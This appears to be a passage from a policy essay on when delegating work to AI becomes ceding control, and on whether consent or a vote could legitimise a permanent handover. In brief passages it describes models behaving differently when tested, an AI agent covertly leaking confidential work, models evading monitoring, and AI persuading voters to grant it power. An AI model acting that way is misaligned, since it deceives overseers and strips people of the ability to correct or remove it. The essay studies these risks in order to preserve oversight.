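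How much verification a treaty needs depends on what the winner of a race would get. If the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world, each side has a strong reason to cheat. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) considers any AI treaty vulnerable for this reason and proposes a public agreement to punish defectors by more than they gained. If the winner would probably lose control as well, racing alone is worse for each side than stopping together, and a country mainly needs to know that the other has stopped. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Bessent's remark makes sense only if the winner would stay in control of what it built.

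A lab that races because of a rival should keep checking that the rival is still a threat. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was far from building one. Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

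## Where delegating tasks ends and ceding control begins

Joseph Rotblat had a single project to leave, the Manhattan Project, but an official who wants no part in ceding control to AI may never see anything as clear as version 2 of the alliance agreement. A government could cede the same control through many small changes, each of which looked like ordinary delegation when ministers approved it.

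### From a budget table to a budget nobody can refuse

Suppose a finance ministry gives an AI system more and more of its work:

1. The AI drafts one table in the annual budget, and officials check every figure.
2. It drafts the whole budget, and ministers revise it line by line.
3. Ministers approve most of the draft without reading it, and the officials who used to write budgets retire.
4. The AI's budget takes effect unless parliament rejects it within 100 days. Parliament can also change the rules, but only during those 100 days.
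5. To save time, parliament shortens the period by one day, then by another, and so on.
6. The period reaches zero, so nobody can refuse the budget or change the rules.

It is clear that people have delegated a task at stage 1 and ceded control of public spending at stage 6. Parliament can read and debate a budget in a hundred days but not in one. Still, it is hard to believe that parliament is in charge with 47 days but not with 46.

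This is a case of the sorites problem, named after the Greek word for a heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand still leaves a heap, so it seems that you could take away every grain and still have one. The version for the budget is:

- With 100 days to object, people control the budget.
- If they control it with *n* days, they control it with *n* − 1.
- So they control it with no days at all.

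Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong. Timothy Williamson holds that there is a sharp boundary but nobody can know where it is. Kit Fine holds that a statement is true only if it is true wherever one could reasonably draw the line, so between perhaps 60 and 20 days it is neither true nor false that people control the budget. Others think truth comes in degrees and each lost day makes the statement slightly less true.

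### Why a blurred line is worse for lexical priority

Suppose a weigher thinks that permanently losing control of the budget would be as bad as 100 million deaths, and that giving up one more day would let the AI save 2 million people. If the loss builds up evenly over the 100 days, giving up each day is as bad as 1 million deaths, and parliament should do it. If the whole loss falls between 60 and 20 days, giving up each day in that range is as bad as 2.5 million deaths. Giving one up is then a mistake, but only as bad as half a million deaths. Even if the entire loss fell on a single day, a wrong guess would be no worse than 98 million deaths.

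Someone who gives control lexical priority has no such limit on the harm a mistake can do. If Williamson is right, keeping one particular day outranks saving any number of lives, and nobody knows which day it is. If every day is equally likely to be that one, each one-day cut has a 1 percent chance of giving up control, so a ranking that covers small chances forbids even the first cut, from 100 days to 99. On Fine's account, the ranking doesn't settle which cuts are allowed between 60 and 20 days, where parliament most needs an answer. If control comes in degrees, every cut takes away a little of it, and the ranking forbids them all. It would also forbid stage 1 if having AI draft the table made officials even slightly worse at drafting it themselves.

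The "secure enough" version of lexical priority avoids this by setting a standard, such as 60 days. Parliament could then go from 61 days to 60 to save some printing costs, but not from 60 to 59 to save 2 million people. A side constraint without exceptions has the same abrupt cutoff, but a sliding threshold doesn't, because a smaller loss of control takes less to justify.

### Chains of slightly smaller losses

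Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz studied jumps of this kind in *Millian Superiorities* (2005). They call one good strongly superior to another if any amount of it, however small, is better than any amount of the other. It is weakly superior if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other. They prove that if the first item in a finite series is even weakly superior to the last, at least one item is weakly superior to the next.

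The proof also works for losses. Suppose that no loss in the series is weakly superior to its neighbour in badness. Then enough of the second loss is at least as bad as any given amount of the first, enough of the third is at least as bad as that amount of the second, and so on, until enough of the last loss is at least as bad as any given amount of the first. This contradicts the starting point. The argument assumes that any two amounts can be compared and that "worse than" is transitive, as Norcross assumed in his chain from death to headaches.

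If one country's permanent loss of its budget is worse than any number of countries losing a single day, there must be a break somewhere in between. For instance, enough countries with 46 days left might be worse off than any number with 47.

Magnus Vinding, who writes about the ethics of suffering, replied to this kind of objection in *Lexical Views Without Abrupt Breaks* (2020) that the two ends of a series can be very far apart without any sudden drop between neighbours. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's own distinction between strong and weak superiority helps to show how, since strong superiority between the ends requires only weak superiority along the way. In this invented example, each further country adds less badness than the one before, and the total approaches a ceiling.

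| Time left to refuse the budget | Badness in one country | Ceiling for any number of countries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 |
| 10 days | 2 | 5 |
| 90 days | 1 | 3 |

One country with no time to refuse has a badness score of 4, so it is worse than any number of countries with 90 days, whose combined score cannot exceed 3. But enough countries with 10 days have a combined score of almost 5, which is worse than one country with no time. Similarly, enough countries with 90 days have a combined score of almost 3, which is worse than one country with 10 days.

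This answers the objection that lexical views need an abrupt break. But it relies on ceilings, which give too little weight to some people's losses, as a ceiling on lives saved does. It also doesn't help a single parliament decide whether to give up its 47th day.

### Governing and finishing a task

Parliament could manage without an exact boundary if it had a good test for recognising when an arrangement cedes control. One possible test is Dario Amodei's distinction between governing society and completing a particular task, such as driving a car or writing software. Castro reports that Amodei complained that Axios had blurred the two.

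But drawing up next year's budget is also a task with a beginning and an end, and an AI that does it every year at stage 6 is governing. Amodei himself wants people to supervise the development of new AI models closely, even though a model is a piece of software, because capabilities could otherwise advance faster than people can control or adapt to. The finished model's power is what matters there. An AI that times a city's traffic lights does govern drivers in a small way, but few people would mind, since the council could replace it next week.

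### The power to take it back

A legal right to take authority back is easy to check, but it can become worthless. British monarchs still have the formal power to refuse a bill that parliament has passed. None has used it since Queen Anne in 1708, and a king who tried today would probably lose the power or the throne. A parliament that hadn't rejected an AI's budget for fifty years might likewise still have the right to reject one but be unable to use it in practice.

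A better test of whether people have ceded control to a system is whether they still have the practical power to remove it, though this isn't enough either. The system must also direct society. No modern country could give up electricity without a great many deaths, but nobody thinks that people have ceded control of society to the power grid, because the grid doesn't decide anything.

Whether ending an arrangement is "impossible" also depends on how much harm it would do, which might be a week of late pensions, a recession or a famine. In version 1 of the alliance agreement, the AI saves 100,000 people a year, so if the governments take the work back, they let about that many people die each year unless they have found another way to save them. They technically still have the power to take it back, but that power is harder to use the better the system works.

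### Setting the aims and understanding the results

Setting an AI's aims may not be enough to keep control of it. In version 2, the governments could write every aim into the agreement before they signed it, but later generations could not change any of them. Aims can also be too broad to direct anything. A ministry that tells an AI to make citizens better off has left it to choose between hospitals, schools and lower taxes.

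The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore", in finance, politics or science. A right to reject a budget would then be of little use, like the veto of Heyns's weapon supervisors. But control doesn't require everyone to understand. Most voters have never understood how a central bank sets interest rates, and they can still elect a government that appoints different bankers. Some people, such as auditors and opposition politicians, do need to understand, but a prisoner may know exactly how the lock works and still be unable to leave, so understanding doesn't give anyone control by itself.

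Even the experts can be misled about how well they understand a system. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives an example in which an AI gets about 67 percent of its tasks right and reviewers catch 70 percent of its errors. The share of finished work that is correct is then

0.667 + (1 − 0.667) × 0.7 ≈ 0.90.

A ministry that looked only at finished budgets would conclude that the AI was right 90 percent of the time and might dismiss the reviewers. Accuracy would then drop to 67 percent. Azevedo therefore argues that an organisation should use the AI's uncorrected work to decide how much to delegate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. Models are already getting better at recognising tests and behaving differently in them.

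### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more careful test in 2018, starting from the debate over autonomous weapons. They wanted to say when people have "meaningful human control" over a machine that acts by itself. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain the two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour changes when the relevant people's reasons change.
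- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

A system can respond to some reasons and miss others. In an example from the philosopher Giulio Mecacci, a self-driving car brakes, merges and gives way when it should, but ignores the driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, an AI might adjust a hospital's funding whenever a minister gave it a good reason to, while failing to account for parliament's plan to reduce the national debt.

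This is the most demanding test so far, but an AI with permanent power might still seem to pass it. Suppose the AI in version 2 consults citizens every week and changes its spending whenever they change their minds, and its chief engineer understands it and answers for what it does. Both conditions appear to hold, but nobody can remove the AI, just as a slave cannot remove a kind master who always asks what he would like.

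A defender of the test could fairly reply that if citizens came to want the AI gone, an AI that ignored this wish would not be tracking their reasons. But if the AI stepped down only because it was built to respond to such wishes, citizens would be relying on it to give up power they had no way to take from it.

The closest thing to a usable test is whether people can, in practice, take back authority over the decisions that steer a society without giving up too much. The best evidence that they can is that they have done so recently. For example, a ministry could write every fifth budget without the AI and keep enough trained officials to do so. If the officials failed, parliament would find out while it still had its 100 days.

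### Losing control without deciding to

These tests all examine arrangements that somebody made. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control without anyone arranging it or any AI seizing power.

They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because they need people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI does most of the work, people lose this leverage even if every law stays the same. The losses can reinforce one another. Companies that run on AI could lobby for rules that suit them, and a state that got most of its revenue from those companies would have less reason to listen to voters.

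Oil states offer a partial comparison, because governments that live on oil and collect little tax have often been less democratic. Norway is an exception, since it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. A state may therefore stay accountable after it stops needing its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, and there is no example of a country that doesn't.

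A ban on ceding control is of little use here because no one does what it forbids. A firm that replaces its accountants with AI hasn't ceded control, and neither has a customer who chooses the firm for its lower prices. Lexical priority and the weighing view handle the problem better because, under both, what matters is how much control people end up with. A defender of the side constraint would need to add a duty to protect control. Locke's idea of government as a trust could supply one, since trustees must look after the fund as well as refrain from giving it away.

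### Handoff inside AI companies

This kind of drift may appear first in the companies that build AI, because they get the newest systems before anyone else. In a report for Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned that governance of AI used inside these companies "appears absent". Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) defined AI handoff as the process by which people hand over significant decision-making power to AI systems. This definition covers both reversible and irreversible arrangements.

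On 23 November 2026, Apollo Research published *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies: Policymakers Need Visibility Today*. According to Mowshowitz, it calls for companies to report how much of the relevant work they have automated, so that governments can see much more of what is happening.

The few public figures show how quickly the amount of delegated work can change. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, reports in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) that Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development by the end of September, up from under 1 percent in February. That share may matter more than the 80 percent of merged code that Claude was writing by June. Writing code to someone else's plan is like drafting the ministry's budget table, whereas leading research is closer to deciding what goes into the budget.

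Neither figure shows whether Anthropic could take the work back. If its staff could carry on without Claude after a difficult month, they have delegated a great deal of work without ceding control. If they would need three years while their rivals kept going, their power to take it back may be little more than a formality, like the power of Queen Anne's successors to refuse a bill. Anthropic would also give up more by taking the work back as Claude improves. When researchers asked Claude to speed up the code for training a small model, it made the code 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. Reports of the kind Apollo wants would be more useful if companies also had to state how long they would need to get work going again without their AI, and to show that they had tried.

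### Sharp rules for blurred boundaries

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a good rule, like a voting age of 18, even though driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 51. Drivers can read their speed, the police can measure it, and driving slower makes a crash less deadly.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) take this approach to another unclear boundary. They want to limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable, but they concede that nobody can say exactly which work does that. So they look for a definition that experts would apply consistently and that companies couldn't escape by relabelling their projects. Where there is doubt, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but it would leave no computing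 power for safety research.

Parliament could do the same with its budget. If the blurred range runs from 60 days to 20, it could forbid any period shorter than 90. This would ban some harmless arrangements, such as a period of 80 days, but lawmakers could argue that a clear rule is worth it. A weigher can easily accept this reasoning, and so can someone who believes in the side constraint, since the rule keeps parliament well away from any breach. The rule is still a problem for lexical priority, because 91 days would be slightly safer than 90, and 92 safer again.

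### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

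The two-person requirement is precise, but regulators and courts will have to decide what "effectively" means. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who qualifies for public benefits, but not drawing up a national budget. The article also applies to one system at a time, so every AI in a country could have a working stop button even if the country depended on them too heavily to stop them all.

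AI agents, which carry out long series of actions by themselves, make effective oversight harder. Baum and colleagues imagine a researcher whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves each one, she might as well write them herself, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she may discover too late that it has been leaking confidential work. A poor system can need a lot of checking. In Azevedo's model, reviewers who catch 65 percent of errors would have to check about 85 percent of an AI's output to raise its accuracy from 55 to 80 percent.

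Baum and colleagues propose that people do more of their oversight before the system acts. People would write down the rules and values it must follow and the situations in which it must stop and ask, then inspect what it did and revise the instructions. Baum and colleagues think this arguably satisfies Article 14. It would work for the ministry's budget too, but only while somebody could still revise the instructions. The governments in version 2 also write instructions in advance, but then lose the power to change them.

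### OpenAI's proposed limit

OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on a sharp line of another kind, based on how capable their models are. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes to measure this by perplexity. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word in a huge body of text. The loss is a measure of how badly it predicts, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

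perplexity = *e*^loss.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). This is a perplexity of about 2.7, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely text fragments. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68 but says he doesn't know what they will be.

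He proposes that developers commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not pass the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. Loss has some of the advantages of a speed limit because it is a single number that companies already record, and before developers finish training a model, they can use it to forecast how strong the model will be.

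But companies can't yet compare their loss figures, because each measures loss on its own private code and divides text into fragments differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses more fragments per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 fragments and the other into 1,300, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.69. The second would appear to have reached Pachocki's danger zone, although it predicts no better. OpenAI staff replied that this difference is easy to adjust for. In this example, measuring loss per letter would fix it.

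### Kaplan's criticism

A more serious problem is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied to Pachocki on the company's behalf. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but pointed out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a second stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. The Rupture Brief and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) report his figures, which compare loss with Anthropic's index of overall capability.

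| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different abilities. GPT-4.5 is less capable than o1 and o3, though it has the lowest loss of the four. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress in that time came from elsewhere.

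Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress a cap on perplexity would leave uncontrolled. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best ones did overall. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

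Kaplan expects them to do just that, and thinks more reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". He also warns that companies could shift a model's perplexity by changing how they train or test it. Zach Stein-Perlman makes a similar objection in the comments on Davidmanheim's post and would limit computing power instead. Davidmanheim thinks companies would find perplexity harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

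Anthropic wants to combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It also suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. A combined measure would be harder to game than a single number, but it would lose some of the simplicity that makes a speed limit work, because companies could argue about how to combine the results.

Even if we could measure capability perfectly, a limit on it would have the same gap as OpenAI's pledge, because it wouldn't restrict how much authority people give to a weaker system. The finance ministry could use the same model, with the same loss, to draft one table at stage 1 and, at stage 6, to set a budget that nobody can refuse.

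## Whether consent or a vote can lift the constraint

The finance ministry didn't ask the voters before it arrived at a budget that nobody can refuse. Suppose it had asked them, or that the governments in version 2 of the alliance agreement had put the permanent transfer to a vote and won. A patient who signs a consent form can't accuse the surgeon of assault for cutting her. Her signature is a waiver, by which the holder of a right releases others from the duty it creates. People can waive most of their rights, so perhaps they can waive their right to govern themselves.

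Consent matters most to people who treat human control over AI as a side constraint, because they think ceding control wrongs someone, and that person might agree to it. Under lexical priority a vote makes no difference, since people who vote control away lose it as completely as people who have it taken from them. People who weigh control against other benefits don't need permission in principle, but they might take a large majority in favor of ceding it as evidence that citizens don't expect to lose much.

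### Whose right it is

If each citizen has a right to an equal share in decisions that bind everyone, nobody else can waive it for her. A majority may raise her taxes but not take away her vote. In version 2 the majority would lose its own votes too, but that doesn't mean she has consented. The governments would therefore need everyone's consent, and even if only one citizen in a million objected, an alliance of a billion people would have 1,000 objectors. Ministers could exempt them from some services, for example by letting them see a human doctor, but a country can't run a separate defence policy for them.

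If the right belongs to a people, a vote may be enough. But the alliance contains several peoples, and a large country can't consent for a small neighbour that refuses. The members can't bind outside states either, since under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't agreed to it. Outsiders may have little to complain about if an AI only runs the alliance's hospitals, but superintelligence could affect everyone. In *The perpetual technological cage*, a signatory of the Superintelligence Statement argues that without a global consensus everyone would share the risks but not the gains.

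### Selling oneself into slavery

John Stuart Mill thought there were some rights that people can't waive. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society should leave adults alone in matters that affect only themselves, but that the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself as a slave. We respect a man's choices for the sake of his liberty, and by selling himself he gives up all future use of it. The principle of freedom, Mill wrote, "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". In *Principles of Political Economy* he added that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, but not when they decide irrevocably what will be best for them in the distant future, because they have no experience of the matter yet and can't change course if they turn out to be wrong.

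Jean-Jacques Rousseau applied a similar argument to whole peoples in *The Social Contract* (1762). A people can let others exercise its power, he held, but it can't hand over its will, and if it simply promises to obey, it stops being a people. He imagined a lawgiver of superior intelligence who understood human passions without feeling any. This lawgiver would draft the laws but have no power to enact them, and he thought the people couldn't give it that power even if they wanted to. On this view, an AI could draft every budget as long as citizens approved each one. But Rousseau also thought the English were free only during elections, because they left law-making to parliament. His principle would rule out nearly every modern democracy, so few people can accept it as an objection to AI without also rejecting their own form of government.

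John Locke argued that a legislature can't give away power it holds in trust, and he thought the people themselves couldn't give it away either. He reasoned that nobody can transfer more power than he has, and nobody has absolute power over his own life, so neither a man nor a society can submit to someone else's absolute power. This argument rests on his belief that people belong to God, which a secular government can't use as a reason. Nozick disagreed with both Locke and Mill, believing that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. Anyone who uses Nozick's constraint to protect human control has to add a reason why people can't waive it.

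Mill's point about irrevocable decisions applies even to kind masters. It therefore still holds for the AI in version 2, although slavery is an imperfect comparison, because slave owners exploit their slaves, while this AI may be kind and leave private life alone. The case against waiver is stronger for a people than for Mill's slave, because most of those who would live under the agreement did not vote for it. Rousseau noted that even if a man could give himself away, he couldn't give away his children. A ban on ceding control mostly protects people who never agreed to cede it, whereas Mill had to interfere with a man for his own good.

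### Whether a ban denies self-government

If a people may not choose to be ruled by AI, then in one respect it does not govern itself. Peoples do sometimes end their own independence, as when East Germany's elected parliament voted in 1990 to join West Germany, and few people deny that it had the right to.

The United Nations set out conditions for such choices in a 1960 resolution on colonies. The people of a territory may merge it into another state if they become equal citizens there, and so gain a vote. They may also choose a looser association if they stay free to change their status later. Version 2 offers neither a vote nor the freedom to change course, so one can respect every choice the resolution allows and still refuse to recognise the choice in Version 2.

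A ban also lets the next electorate reconsider, whereas a permanent transfer doesn't. A critic could object that this sacrifices one choice now to protect many later, which would be an odd argument for someone who believes in constraints. But Mill's argument doesn't depend on the number of choices protected. He holds that the reason for deferring to a choice no longer applies when the choice ends the chooser's power to choose.

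A right that cannot be waived would forbid giving an AI permanent control even if a pathogen would otherwise kill everyone and every living person voted for the transfer. Later generations would avoid AI rule only because they would never exist. Someone who finds this absurd can add a threshold of harm above which the right no longer applies, or hold that the right can be waived in principle but that doing so requires far more than a majority vote.

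### The Lisbon judgment

In 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to decide who may give away a country's power to govern itself. Several German politicians had challenged the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave the European Union more powers. They relied partly on the right to vote, which would mean little if the elected parliament had nothing left to decide.

The Court allowed the treaty on 30 June, but ordered parliament to strengthen its own role before Germany ratified. It distinguished three kinds of transfer:

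- Parliament may give the Union specific, limited powers, and the Court noted that Germany could still leave.
- Parliament may not give the Union the power to decide for itself what powers it has.
- No German institution may make the country part of a European federal state. Because that would transfer sovereignty irrevocably, only the German people can decide it directly.

The Court also listed subjects on which a democracy must keep enough room to decide for itself, including criminal law, the use of force, taxing and spending, social policy and education. Legal scholars have criticised this list as arbitrary, though almost any such list would include taxing and spending. If the same reasoning applied to AI, ministers could sign version 1, which is meant to be reversible, but a parliament could not approve version 2.

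It is less clear whether the German people could approve version 2 themselves. Germany's constitution forbids amending its principles of democracy and human dignity, and the Court expressly left open whether those principles would also bind a people writing a new constitution. Germans would also still elect a parliament in a European federal state. The judgment is therefore good support for taking the decision away from ministers, but it doesn't settle whether anyone else may make it.

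### Article 22

European data protection law is more permissive about individual consent. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. A company may still automate such a decision if the person explicitly consents, if a contract requires it, or if a law authorises it and includes safeguards.

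Someone who has consented may still ask for a person to intervene, contest the result, and withdraw her consent at any time. So the law lets people waive the protection for one decision after another, but it doesn't let them give up the means of getting it back. The regulation also warns against relying on consent when one side is much more powerful than the other, particularly when that side is a public authority. A citizen who needs a pension, for example, can hardly refuse the ministry's terms.

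In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily, even though the lender makes the final choice. By that standard, a minister who signs whatever budget the AI produces has left the decision to the AI.

Article 22 suits decisions about individuals. It can't authorise an AI to run a country, because a citizen who withdrew her consent would still live under the same budget as everyone else. But it shows that lawmakers can permit a great deal of automation by consent without making any of it permanent.

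### People who can't vote yet

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not dispose of it. From French mortality tables he calculated that half of all adults alive on a given day would be dead in about 19 years, so he proposed that every law and constitution expire after that time. Madison replied that some burdens, such as debts from a war of independence, also benefit later generations, and that people can be taken to accept laws they don't repeal.

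Longer lives would lengthen Jefferson's period. If everyone voted from 18, lived to 80, and the same number were born each year, half the electorate would be new 31 years after a vote, and all of it after 62. Madison's point about tacit acceptance does not apply to version 2, because later citizens could not repeal the agreement.

Even if future people would agree to a handover if asked, as a supporter might argue, that would not amount to consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. The AI could also survey each new generation and find that nearly everyone was content. That would be good evidence that it governs well, but it would not show consent, because people who objected would still have to stay under its rule.

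A stranger reply is that future people seem to have no complaint about a permanent transfer, because without it they would never have been born. The transfer would change how people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations everyone alive would owe their existence to it. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. But a child whose parents met only because slave traders had captured them both is still wronged by whoever enslaves her. The reply works better against the claim that a transfer harms future people than against the claim that it violates their rights.

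Refusing version 2 is also a decision made for people who can't vote. Some of them will die of diseases the AI could have cured, which gives them a serious claim. But the survivors could reverse the decision, unlike the citizens under version 2.

### Agreeing to something nobody understands

Doctors must normally tell patients what a treatment involves, its risks and the alternatives. No minister could give voters that information about permanently transferring control to an AI, because nobody knows how the system would behave in 200 years.

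Ignorance doesn't always make consent invalid. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug agree to risks that nobody can specify, but under the Nuremberg Code of 1947 they may stop taking part. Patients can also agree to an irreversible operation such as an amputation, but surgeons know from thousands of cases what usually happens. Version 2 combines the drug trial's uncertainty with the amputation's permanence. Voters could know that they were taking an enormous gamble, and that knowledge may be enough for valid consent when a person gambles only with her own life.

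### Persuasion by the AI itself

English courts presume undue influence when a client makes a large gift to her own solicitor, and may cancel the gift unless she had independent advice. An AI that helped voters decide whether to give it power would be in a position similar to the solicitor's, and so would the company that owned it.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive such a system could be. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, championship debaters and professional canvassers, and many competed for cash prizes. In three of the experiments, the persuaders argued for positions on policy issues, and the researchers compared participants' attitudes afterwards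 with those of a control group.

In the first two experiments, AI moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 percentage points. It beat debaters by 4.1 points even after they had practised against it and seen what it would have written. It beat the canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, by 5.9 points. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting the position, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

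In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, while canvassers raised them by about 7 pence, even though the canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to a person's writing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated with their feeling that the persuader had lied. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that the methods that made models more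 persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This fading is reassuring in ordinary politics, where voters can remove a government once the campaign's effect has worn off. It is not reassuring for a permanent transfer of control, because the AI's supporters would need people to be persuaded only on the day of the vote.

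Real voters could also close the chat window, and nobody in these experiments was voting on whether to give an AI power, so the results don't show how many votes a campaign would change. They do suggest some precautions. A government could ban AI systems from campaigning on their own authority, or limit them to campaigning at human speed. It could also require a second vote a year later, though the campaigners could return before that vote.

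Votes on handing over power could be unfair long before AI. In December 1851, weeks after seizing power and arresting his opponents, Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte asked French voters to approve his authority, and about 92 percent of those who voted did. His rule still ended after military defeat in 1870, but an AI ruler might never be defeated, which could make its rule permanent.

### What "strong public buy-in" would mean

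The Future of Life Institute's Superintelligence Statement and Pro-Human AI Declaration would both ban superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement on its safety and "strong public buy-in". The statement requires scientists to agree that developers "will" build it safely, while the declaration requires them to agree only that developers "can". The statement's condition is stricter, because a careless company may build superintelligence unsafely even if it is possible to build it safely.

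Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, describes it as a request for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense, according to Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. His description fits the scientific condition, but public buy-in is a further condition, because the public could refuse even a perfectly safe technology.

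Neither document specifies what percentage counts as buy-in, which public must give it or who would measure it. Meeting the conditions still wouldn't authorise version 2, because superintelligence would have to be controllable. The declaration also requires democratic support for major changes in AI's role in society, but it forbids irreversible limits on people's agency over their future, so voters couldn't choose to give up that agency permanently.

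Judged by polls, developers currently lack public consent to build superintelligent AI, at least in the United States. In *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, Mousicos (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette in late September. The survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Fifty-eight percent opposed companies building it, and 61 percent thought people would keep little or no control over it. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published with the Superintelligence Statement, 64 percent said superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for this position, so other pollsters' findings are better evidence.

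Support for stopping depends on what pollsters offer as the alternative:

- According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), 68 percent supported a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence.
- When Quinnipiac University gave American adults four options in September, only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated. Another 47 percent chose to slow down, as Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out.
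- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development and not stop it.

People value control in the abstract, too. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults in July and August, which used an online panel that was not a random sample and weighted the answers to match the population. When made to choose, voters lean towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control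 of AI*.

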